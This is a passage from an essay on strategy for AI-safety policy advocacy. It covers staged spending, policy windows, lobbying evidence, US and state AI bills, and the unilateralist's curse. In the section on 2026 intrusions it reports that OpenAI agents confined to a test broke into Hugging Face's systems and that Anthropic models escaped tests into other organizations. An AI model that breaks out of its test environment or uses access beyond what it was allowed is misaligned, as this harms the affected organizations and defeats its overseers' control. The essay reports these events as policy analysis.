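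0.20 × $18 million − 0.35 × $5.5 million − $0.5 million = $1.175 million.

The mistakes remove more than half the gain. Even after an encouraging first stage, the chance that the coalition is real is only 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%. If the staff were right less than about 64% of the time, the plan would lose money. The staff could improve their accuracy by asking possible members to contribute cash or sign something in public, since people find it easier to sound enthusiastic than to do either.

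### The probabilities are still there

The builder will like a plan that starts small, and the affordable-loss rule might allow the same first $0.5 million. But that rule leaves out the value of the second stage. The staged plan applies the ranker's expected-value calculation to a sequence of decisions, so it requires her probabilities.

A staged plan still needs probability estimates, but they don't have to be very precise. Committing all the money at once makes sense only if the chance of a strong coalition is above one in three. Staging is worthwhile above 4% if the first stage is perfectly informative, and above about 14% if it is right 80% of the time. A board that can't choose between 20% and 40% can therefore still approve the first stage, but a board that has no idea whether the chance is 1% or 40% can't justify it by this arithmetic.

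Traders in financial options can often work out what an option is worth from the market price of the underlying share. Pindyck shows that the same method works for the factory if people can trade widgets. When nothing suitable is traded, as with an audit law, the planner has to calculate the value of each course from her own estimates.

Management scholars disagree about how much this limits the theory. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, think real options suit measurable risks but work less well under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities can't be measured. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that conventional methods can already handle measurable risks, and that options are attractive partly because they help people exercise judgment when they can't measure the probabilities. Both views seem right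 to me about different uses of the theory. People need probabilities to calculate an option's value, but even without them they can keep their spending low until they know more.

### Why projects survive bad news

The $2.625 million depends on the board stopping when the staff find no coalition. Adner and Levinthal doubt that organizations do this reliably when a project's goals can change. They point out that paying in installments limits losses only if the organization is prepared to withhold later payments.

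This decision is easier for the owner of a financial option. She can't affect the share price, she can look up what her option is worth, and it expires on a fixed date. A company developing a new technology affects the result by its own work, has no market price to consult and can usually put off the deadline. It also can't prove that the project has failed, because after each disappointment there is something else to try. A product that nobody bought this year might sell next year, or to different customers, or after a redesign.

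The people closest to the project are the least willing to end it. An executive with many projects can treat each as an option, but Adner and Levinthal describe a manager whose career depends on a single project as "being the option". Managers at one technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had decided to end but kept giving more time.

A small advocacy organization is badly placed to resist this. If the first stage turns up no coalition, the staff can say that an election is coming, that the insurers were friendlier than expected, or that an insurance requirement would work just as well. Any of these may be true, and if the board disagrees, ten people may lose their jobs. If the board gives in and spends the $5.5 million in more than 64% of the cases where there is no coalition, staging is worth nothing, even with a perfect signal. With a signal that is right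 80% of the time, the limit is 44%.

Carrying on can even be rational by the time the board considers it. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) calls this rational escalation. Suppose the Audit Campaign has spent $5 million without finding its coalition, and the last $1 million would add 0.8 percentage points to the law's chances. That gain is worth $1.2 million, so the board should pay, although it would never have agreed to spend $6 million on it. As the money is spent, the remaining cost falls and continuing becomes easier to justify, so a board that means to stop has to do so early, while most of the cost is still ahead.

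Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix a project's scope, milestones and deadline before it starts. They admit that a company that holds a project to its original aim will waste some of what it discovers along the way. The Audit Campaign would waste such a discovery if a rule to stop without a coalition for the *law* also ended its work on insurance, which by one estimate was worth more than the original campaign. The builder wants the freedom to change the goal and the ranker wants losses limited to $0.5 million, and it is hard to do both in the same project.

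### Do the criteria have to be rigid?

McGrath and colleagues think Adner and Levinthal define flexibility too narrowly, because an organization can also respond to news by making a project larger or smaller, delaying it or redirecting it. They also object to fixing the criteria in advance, because a company can't know at the start what it will learn later. They compare the company to a captain who sails up an uncharted river to look for gold. She has to change course as the river bends, and may find that the gold is nearer the coast than anyone thought and easier to reach by railroad than by boat. If she had promised to turn back unless she found gold at a particular bend, she would have missed it.

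An organization can also stop a failing project by bringing in a new manager, announcing a spending limit in public, or having people who didn't start the project evaluate it. In a study of the baggage system at Denver's airport, managers went through four steps before giving up on their original course, and only one involved comparing the project's value with earlier expectations.

A good example of staging commitments is a corporate team that McGrath advised in 2001. The team wanted to put Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, into public places, and had planned a large, irreversible investment. The revised plan began with small markets where customers would pay for a solution that used the existing technology. Because the company had spent so little, it was easier to close the venture later and add the project to an existing business.

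The example is encouraging, but it is one case, told by the adviser, and the company did stop, which Adner and Levinthal say is rare. McGrath and colleagues themselves mention a study in which companies that expanded abroad, supposedly gaining flexibility, did not limit their losses. They attribute famous corporate failures to companies not applying options reasoning in a disciplined way. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics were treating a real tradeoff as a mere problem of implementation.

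Adner and Levinthal have the stronger argument for AI safety, where failure can stay hidden for years. But the board can keep some of the builder's flexibility by treating any new goal as a new project. If the staff recruit insurers instead of a coalition, the campaign for the law ends, and they can ask for a separate budget for the insurance requirement. The board would then compare that request with other possible uses of the $5.5 million, rather than let the money go to the new goal by default.

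### Radical optionality

Governments can create options too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. Winter and Bullock both work at LawAI, a legal research group. Their argument rests on four assumptions.

1. AI may bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
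2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with that much military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for it.

The last assumption separates this from simply waiting. A government that does nothing now will lack the experts and information to choose well later. Building that capacity gives it a foothold from which it can decide whether to make the larger investment in regulation.

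Most of Winter and Bullock's policies are about information and people. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency. The law would protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, help companies guard against theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. Winter and Bullock also oppose overriding state AI laws before there is a federal policy to replace them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be slow to correct a mistake.

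They also want independent audits once the reporting rules are in place, and think the burden on companies would be fairly small. They like rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. The Audit Campaign could use this idea to turn its law into an option. It could ask the legislature to set up and fund an office for licensing auditors now, and to make audits compulsory once a test shows that models have dangerous abilities.

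It makes sense to keep the details adjustable because they can become outdated quickly. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney recalls that two or three years ago, people in safety research wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what humans want. Many now want to leave that research out because it can also teach models to evade safety measures, so a law that had required its inclusion would now be doing harm.

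Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because they think governments should be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money because the other 5% could improve the most important invention in history. That reasoning is too permissive. It would justify almost any project that might help, so a government can't use it to decide which to do first. Political capital is also much scarcer than money and may be the tighter limit. Watney estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests models, would cost about $84 million a year, which is trivial for a national government. But if Congress passes a few dozen laws a year, the effort that goes into a reporting law may leave less for a stronger one.

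Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. The objection is serious for an argument about options. An investor can't lose more than the price of her option, because she'll exercise it only when that is profitable. But citizens don't decide when their government uses its powers, so a misused option could leave them worse off than having none.

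### When waiting is the irreversible choice

A harder objection is that waiting may rule out effective action on AI later. Pindyck's company loses a year's sales by waiting but can still enter the widget market afterwards. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. If AI systems take control, as Christiano fears, no later law will help. Anyone who expects this soon will see waiting as the irreversible choice, since a legislature could still repeal a clumsy law.

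Winter and Bullock also warn that if governments start building capacity only once the dangers are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed. But their fourth assumption poses a problem for their argument if progress is fast. Suppose a capable agency takes three years to build, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in any given year, which applies Christiano's figure for a single year to every year. The chance that the agency is ready in time is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If the yearly chance is 10%, it is about 73%. The option is worth taking at the lower yearly chance but doubtful at the higher one, unless the government also acts to slow development.

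Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, supports building options but thinks institutions may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years. He notes that people had about 25 years to build the institutions of the nuclear age, and it still took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests. He suggests building technical bodies outside government, where they can grow faster, and attaching them to it later if necessary.

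Winter and Bullock can also reply that stricter policies face the same shortage of time, since a ban on dangerous training runs would need inspectors who know what to look for. They think a treaty or moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want one should therefore support Winter and Bullock's measures in the meantime. That is fair as long as the two campaigns aren't competing for the same legislators' attention. Winter and Bullock also dispute that restriction is the safe choice, since authoritarian countries might continue their research and powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes.

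Options theory can favor committing early, since the cost of delay is part of the calculation. Pindyck says that the more expensive it is to delay, the less irreversibility matters to the decision. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that a company may do better to commit early if a rival could get in first.

For the Audit Campaign, suppose the first stage gives a perfect answer but the delay destroys a fraction *d* of what the second stage would have achieved. The plan breaks even when

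0.25 × [$18 million × (1 − *d*) − $5.5 million] − $0.5 million = 0,

which gives *d* ≈ 58%. The 12 points could fall to 5 before the staged plan was no better than doing nothing. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the limit is only about 33%.

Christiano's estimate gives a rough idea of how long the first stage can take. If superintelligence would make the law useless, and has the same one-in-three chance of arriving every year, a year's delay cuts the campaign's expected effect by a third, just enough to cancel the gain from the less reliable signal. But the first stage can be shorter than a year. The $0.5 million pays for two and a half person-years, which is ten months of work for three people or three months for all ten staff. With these odds and the less reliable signal, the plan is worth about $140,000 if three people carry out the first stage and about $830,000 if all ten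 do.

The case for staging weakens as the law becomes more valuable. With a perfect signal, staging saves an average of $4.125 million compared with committing at once, whatever the law is worth, but the loss from delay grows with the law's value. If a three-month delay destroys a tenth of the effect, committing at once is better when the law is worth more than about $1.4 billion to its backers. Someone who expects the law to make human extinction noticeably less likely would value it at far more than that. But if she knows of other projects as good as this one, the $5.5 million she might save is worth more than its face value, so she should still consider what else the money could do.

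The staff can also commit different parts of the $5.5 million at different times. If the legislative session is about to end, they can start looking for a sponsor while still testing the coalition, but hold back the advertising budget, since delaying the ads by three months loses little.

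## Preparing for openings in policy

The Audit Campaign's staff have held back their advertising budget and must now decide what would make them spend it. They can't get a reliable base rate for laws like theirs, and most people who work on legislation work without one. Experienced advocates often prepare a proposal and then wait for a policy window, a short period when a proposal that was politically impossible can pass.

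The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in a 1984 book, after 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy. He thought three things happen largely independently in Washington. Problems compete for officials' attention. Specialists circulate and revise proposals for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Elections, the public mood and pressure groups change what politicians want. A window opens when a problem or a political change makes officials want to act, and policy then changes if somebody has a proposal ready to attach to it.

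So a solution often exists before the problem it ends up solving. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this part of the theory to a 1972 paper on "garbage can" decisions, which described organizations as collections of problems, solutions and people that combine unpredictably.

### What to have ready

*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) turns Kingdon's theory into advice. Officials' attention can shift in days, but a workable proposal for a major change takes years or decades to develop. Kingdon wrote that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." The proposal has to work and be acceptable to enough of the people involved, which usually means letting them debate and change it beforehand. More evidence rarely gets a problem noticed. Tobacco campaigners had strong medical evidence, but they also talked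 about harm to children and estimated what smoking cost the economy.

The Audit Campaign should therefore have a draft bill, a cost estimate for the office that would license auditors, and the results of its trial audit. Cairney adds that advocates can save years by copying a law that has already passed elsewhere, or by taking their proposal to a more receptive part of government. They can also plan for some windows in advance, since a study of Canadian politics found that elections, whose timing is roughly known, were the most frequent source of them. Cairney also warns that officials in a hurry tend to choose vague solutions, so the campaign could win a law that promises "independent assessment" without defining it.

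The staff can work out what this preparation is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an opening within three years. Without one, the law has a 1% chance of passing whatever the staff do. With one, it has an 11% chance if they have done nothing and a 26% chance if they have a bill and a coalition ready. Then the law's chances are

without the campaign: 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.03

with the campaign: 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.06.

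These are the same totals as in the staff's table of four conditions, but now the whole gain comes from the futures with an opening. In the other four-fifths, the campaign achieves nothing, however well the staff do their jobs. It makes sense for them to pay for the draft and the coalition now, since those take longer to build than an opening is likely to last, and to save the advertising money until one comes. If they spend it in a quiet first year, they may have a good bill but no money left to promote it when an opening arrives.

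Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to past events than to future ones, and Cairney complains that most scholars use it superficially. As with the trial audit, the staff should write down their expectations beforehand, including which events would count as an opening and what they would do in the first week.

### What happened to 98 lobbying campaigns

Famous victories are a poor guide to how often advocacy works. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) sampled ordinary campaigns instead. The researchers picked organizations at random from US lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what the government pays for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people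 between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

According to a synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute calls the other 40% very good by Washington's standards, because opposing forces are usually evenly matched. But 40% would be a poor replacement for the ranker's 3%, because many of the 98 issues were small adjustments to existing programs and few resembled the first national law of its kind.

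Money was a poor predictor of success. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. No measure of a single organization's resources had a correlation with success as high as 0.10. Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, as when phone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to oppose a telephone tax. And when one side starts spending, its opponents usually do too.

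Because of the second reason, a weak correlation doesn't show that an extra dollar is useless. If both sides spend heavily on close fights, the money could matter a great deal to each of them and still not predict the winner. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98 issues with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared the positions of leading interest groups and industries with what the government did on about 2,000 policy questions and found that these groups had substantial influence. Both results could be right, since the few most powerful groups may often get their way even though spending makes little difference in a typical fight.

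Two other findings are more useful to the Audit Campaign. Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success, so a campaign for a new law starts at a disadvantage that its budget may not overcome. The side with more allies among committee chairs and senior agency officials was also somewhat more likely to win. The staff planned to spend nothing on getting the bill through committee, so their table puts the chance of that at 0.4 with or without the campaign. Persuading one committee chair to want the bill might be a better use of their time than some of the advertising.

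### Judging the advocates

If most good campaigns fail, a funder can't learn much from any one result. In 2011 the political scientist Steven Teles and the writer Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that foundations should evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. Unlike a food bank, which can count meals every day, a political cause can make no progress for decades and then succeed in a month. Its opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may not work again. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, worked until it became common. Teles and Schmitt would therefore judge an organization by whether it notices political changes early, understands its opponents and changes its tactics when they stop working.

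They are especially wary of interim goals. A campaign that promises its funder a certain number of co-sponsors, or a small bill as a first step, will look well run if it delivers them. But legislators may feel the small bill has dealt with the problem, and an early win can alert the opposition.

In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the advocate is trying to hit a polluter. The result depends almost entirely on the spin, but an advocate who hasn't loaded a bullet will miss even when the right chamber comes up. He thinks people nearly always read too much into political victories, because a group with a terrible strategy may have won by luck.

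The argument is more persuasive about results than about adaptability. Teles and Schmitt support it with examples but offer no data showing that funders who judge advocates this way choose better ones. They want grant officers to rely on trained judgment and close knowledge of the people involved, which can easily lead officers to fund their friends. Teles said he meant the article to shield advocates from bad evaluation, but it could protect weak organizations as easily as good ones. A funder could at least ask the Audit Campaign to describe the last time events surprised it, what it changed as a result, and what it had written down beforehand.

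### A treaty that passed and a bill that didn't

In October 1992 six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments were negotiating about mines under rules that let any one government block an agreement. In May 1996 those talks produced new restrictions but no ban. A sensible forecaster would then have given very low odds that most governments would sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

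That October, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that favored a ban. At the end, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy invited them all to come back and sign a treaty within about a year. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, recalled in her Nobel lecture that the campaigners cheered, while even the governments on their side were horrified. Austrian diplomats drafted a text, and 122 governments signed the treaty in December 1997.

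Preparation best explains this result. The campaigners had spent four years documenting injuries and persuading governments one at a time, so Axworthy had people to invite and a simple demand to put to them. Luck also helped. Axworthy had been foreign minister for less than a year, and in January 1997 Princess Diana drew worldwide press coverage to a minefield in Angola.

Supporters also left the forum where the governments most likely to object had a veto. That let them agree on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia have withdrawn since 2025. The treaty still did a lot of good, because dozens of other countries had used or stockpiled mines. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would miss nearly all the leading developers.

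The campaign for a US cap-and-trade law looked far more promising. Under cap and trade, the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Both major presidential candidates in 2008 supported the policy, and the House passed a bill in June 2009. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes more than a decade of work behind the campaign, which had a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, a wide range of environmental groups that agreed on one policy, and support from large businesses. But the bill never reached the Senate floor, and Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010.

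Teles and Schmitt compare it with the health care law Congress passed that March. Health care advocates had also spent many years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and had given the presidential candidates a workable plan in advance. Teles and Schmitt suspect the difference may have been mainly dumb luck.

Lack of preparation can't explain the bill's failure. The Democrats took up health care first, unemployment was near 10%, and in January 2010 they lost the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to overcome a filibuster. In April, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. The senators negotiating the bill had been offering more offshore drilling in return for votes, and the spill made that bargain much harder to defend. Bad luck best explains the timing, though some critics also blame the advocates for negotiating with companies instead of organizing voters.

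A prepared coalition can still lose when a policy window opens. The landmine campaign won, but the cap-and-trade campaign lost despite having a coalition, a bill and a window. Two cases can't show which difference between them mattered most, but one stands out: opponents of the landmine treaty could only refuse to sign it, while 41 senators could block the climate bill. The Audit Campaign also needs the Senate, so it shares the cap-and-trade campaign's weaker position.

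### State laws on AI

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The legislature passed it easily that August over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

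The sponsors had prepared well, and bad luck had little to do with the veto. A forecast would have helped. Newsom vetoed roughly one bill in six that year, so the base rate alone was a reason for concern. Less than two weeks before the veto, he also said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry. Nobody could have been sure what he would do, but a planner who worked backwards from his signature would have spent more of the summer finding out what he would sign.

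Wiener did that the following year. Newsom had asked a group of academics to recommend rules for advanced AI, and Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around their report. The bill required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Preparation explains this outcome, especially the kind of adaptation that Teles and Schmitt recommend. Adapting also meant giving up independent audits, which a July draft had required from 2030 but legislators removed before the final vote.

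New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature by wide margins in June 2025. Those margins were weak evidence that it would become law, since California's SB 1047 had also passed easily before being vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the RAISE Act until December, and then on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to resemble California's SB 53. This is what Cairney means by importing a solution that people elsewhere have already debated. New York got its law mainly because of preparation, much of it done in California.

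Neither law would have mattered much if Congress had stopped states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. At least one member who voted for the bill said later that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. On June 29 the moratorium still seemed likely to survive in some form, because Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading critic, had agreed to a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz. She abandoned the deal the next day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

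A forecaster would have had good reason to expect a close vote, even though the margin makes the result look inevitable in hindsight. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose, as the last people to join do in a threshold model. State attorneys general, governors and child safety groups had been lobbying against it for weeks, so the result came mostly from preparation, with some luck in the timing of one senator's change of mind. The opponents were also defending the states' existing powers, and defending the status quo was the easier side in the study of 98 issues. An AI safety group would have been badly mistaken to take the 99 votes as support for new regulation.

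### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a campaign group that briefs legislators about the danger of human extinction from AI. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group proposes that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the UK Parliament had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes running the group's work in Canada almost alone. Since his first meeting in July 2025, he has given more than 200 briefings and spoken with more than 135 legislators, nearly a third of Parliament, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 now publicly support the campaign's statement, which came out in June 2026. Most people would probably have expected one former AI safety scientist to get far fewer meetings.

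The work also seems cheap. If he costs $200,000 a year, like one of the Audit Campaign's staff, seventeen months of his time comes to about $2,100 per legislator. At that price, briefing all 535 members of the US Congress would cost about $1.1 million, although they are probably harder to reach.

Preparation explains how ControlAI got the meetings, but it's too early to say what the meetings have achieved. Canada hasn't prohibited superintelligence, and signing a statement is much less politically risky for a legislator than voting against the government. Some supporters may have signed because of the summer's news, or agreed to meet because they were already worried. ControlAI could test whether the meetings lead to signatures by inviting legislators in random order and checking whether those it invites first are more likely to sign. The briefings may matter most when an event creates an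 opening for policy, because legislators who already understand the issue can act faster.

### Did the intrusions of 2026 open a window?

Anton Leicht's March 2025 essay *Against Wake-Up Calls* predicted that dramatic effects of AI might soon reshape AI policy and that nobody was prepared for this, although some people thought they were. The first part came true in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken out of tests and into other organizations' systems.

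House members responded quickly, and by July 23 they had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The leading companies would have to build a kill switch, which the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). SB 1047 had already included a shutdown requirement two years earlier. In early September, a Democrat and a Republican introduced another bill, which would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

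But Congress could not pass legislation for much of the time that the intrusions were fresh news. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted on September 4 that the Senate would be on summer break until September 14. After that, legislators had to campaign for an election.

A single resignation may have moved senators more than the break-in did, and it would have been hard to forecast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in early September, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that this was the main reason three senators, including Cruz, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill.

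AI companies were ready too. On September 9, OpenAI changed its position and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned (Euronews, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, which include testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before a model is released. That is close to what the Audit Campaign wants, though OpenAI, like the developer in the trial audit, may prefer an audit that is easy to pass. Advocates who don't have their own draft ready will probably have to comment on one that someone else wrote.

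Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in mid-September that legislators were still divided despite the attention. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for passing AI safety legislation before the November election had essentially closed. Senator John Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it. He planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower requirement for a kill switch that the companies would control. He would use a procedure that any one senator can block.

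Other legislators used the attention to state their positions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend, the chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for any damage their systems cause.

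California moved faster, and in September Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. LaCasse reports that under SB 813 a state agency must designate independent organizations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. Under AB 1405, the agency must set up a mandatory register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, seventeen months before the break-in, and neither had passed that year. Their sponsors had proposals ready, and that preparation best explains the result. It is harder to say whether the intrusions made the difference, because both bills might have passed in 2026 anyway. California had dropped or vetoed audit requirements twice before passing a version on the third attempt, which is roughly the slow softening that Kingdon described.

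### Where things stood in December 2026

The policy window in Washington reopened. On November 19, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed an AI safety caucus, citing the July break-in as a reason. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

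| Bill | Who would test the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft for discussion) | government staff inside the companies | government safety standards, and limits on how fast AI capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | independent organizations | developers need a license before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent organizations | no binding federal safety standards |

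Two of the three bills would give the Audit Campaign much of what it wants. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and just one of them was a Republican. The Republican who helped lead the original FRONTIER Act had not signed up to the revised version. Hashim and colleagues call the bills an immensely positive sign because politicians had moved from vague statements to detailed text in a few months. That fairly describes the agenda, but Congress had still not passed a law.

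The White House was first to act on audits, when one of its bodies, the SI Force, told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Two weeks earlier, Smalley had described the White House as firmly opposed to regulating AI, so probably few people were planning for such a deadline. An organization with a tested audit method and trained auditors could have been useful within days, while one that had prepared only for a floor vote would have had little to offer. A later administration can drop the requirement more easily than it could repeal a law.

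Luck best explains when the federal window opened, because no advocate chose the date of the break-in or of Coxon's resignation. Preparation explains a good part of which proposals were under consideration afterwards. Forecasts did reasonably well at predicting in general terms that something alarming would happen, and Kennedy's short-range forecast about Congress has been accurate so far. But the Audit Campaign could not have learned from any of these forecasts in 2025 that it needed to have its bill ready by July 2026.

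The next opening is easier to predict. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the staff could have known years ago that a new Congress would start that month. Before then, they should check that their proposal, unlike the climate bill's drilling provisions, fits the accident that made people listen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. An opponent could argue that compulsory audits would mean more tests of that kind, so the draft bill needs rules for running them safely.

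Even if a bill passes, it could take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Christiano's one-in-three figure held every year, the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive within those eighteen months would be about 54%. The staff could reasonably trade some of what they want in the bill for an earlier start date.

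## Limiting harm and deciding when to stop

Unlike a founder who puts his savings into a company, the Audit Campaign is mostly risking what belongs to other people. Donors gave it the $6 million, and if it makes enemies in Congress, other AI safety groups will have to deal with them too.

Losses to other groups can be nearly as large as the gains. Suppose that if the audit law fails, legislators are so tired of the subject that the weaker rule on publishing test results becomes less likely to pass, and its chances fall from 60% to 50%. The board valued that rule at 20, so the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Even with the campaign, the law has a 94% chance of failing. The campaign's net gain is then

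3 − 0.94 × 2 ≈ 1.1,

a little over a third of the ranker's figure. The affordable-loss rule would miss this.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some harmful acts happen if just one organization goes ahead. Say ten groups want AI legislation, and each is considering attack ads against an undecided committee chair. The ads would in fact turn her against all ten groups. Each group has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging them worthwhile, but if the groups decide independently, the chance that at least one runs the ads is

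1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone is well-meaning and nobody's judgment is biased. People's estimates of an act's value scatter around the truth, and the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. In the paper's model, if the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, there is about a 50% chance that at least one person in a group of four will act. One of the paper's examples is Australia's rabbit plague. Many people could have started it, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859.

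The simplest remedy is to talk to the other groups first. If that isn't possible, each group can assume that it is the most optimistic one and demand a better case before it acts. The groups can also vote and run the ads only if at least six of the ten are in favor, which lowers the chance of a mistake from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. That figure is right only if the groups make their mistakes independently. AI safety organizations hire from the same programs and read the same blogs, so they may make the same mistakes. If all ten always did, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

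Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favor their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better. One reader more usefully pointed out that the model assumes everyone wants the same thing, whereas many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what he exposed. AI safety groups mostly share an aim, so each has more reason than Ellsberg did to take the others' doubts seriously.

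Another reader suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The Audit Campaign can publish an unpopular argument for audits without asking anyone, but it should consult the other groups before it attacks a legislator they all need.

### Long odds as an excuse

Readers of Ladish's post on playing to your outs worried that it would encourage reckless or violent acts. Ladish answered that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work, so nobody should mistake them for outs. One reader pointed out that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to think of than one that solves the problem, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

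His first answer is true but too weak, because it makes the case against violence depend on a forecast of whether violence would work. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die may well get that forecast wrong. An organization should rule violence out whatever the forecast, because attacking people is wrong and because the person making the forecast is least able to check it. The Audit Campaign can put violence first on its list of things it will not do.

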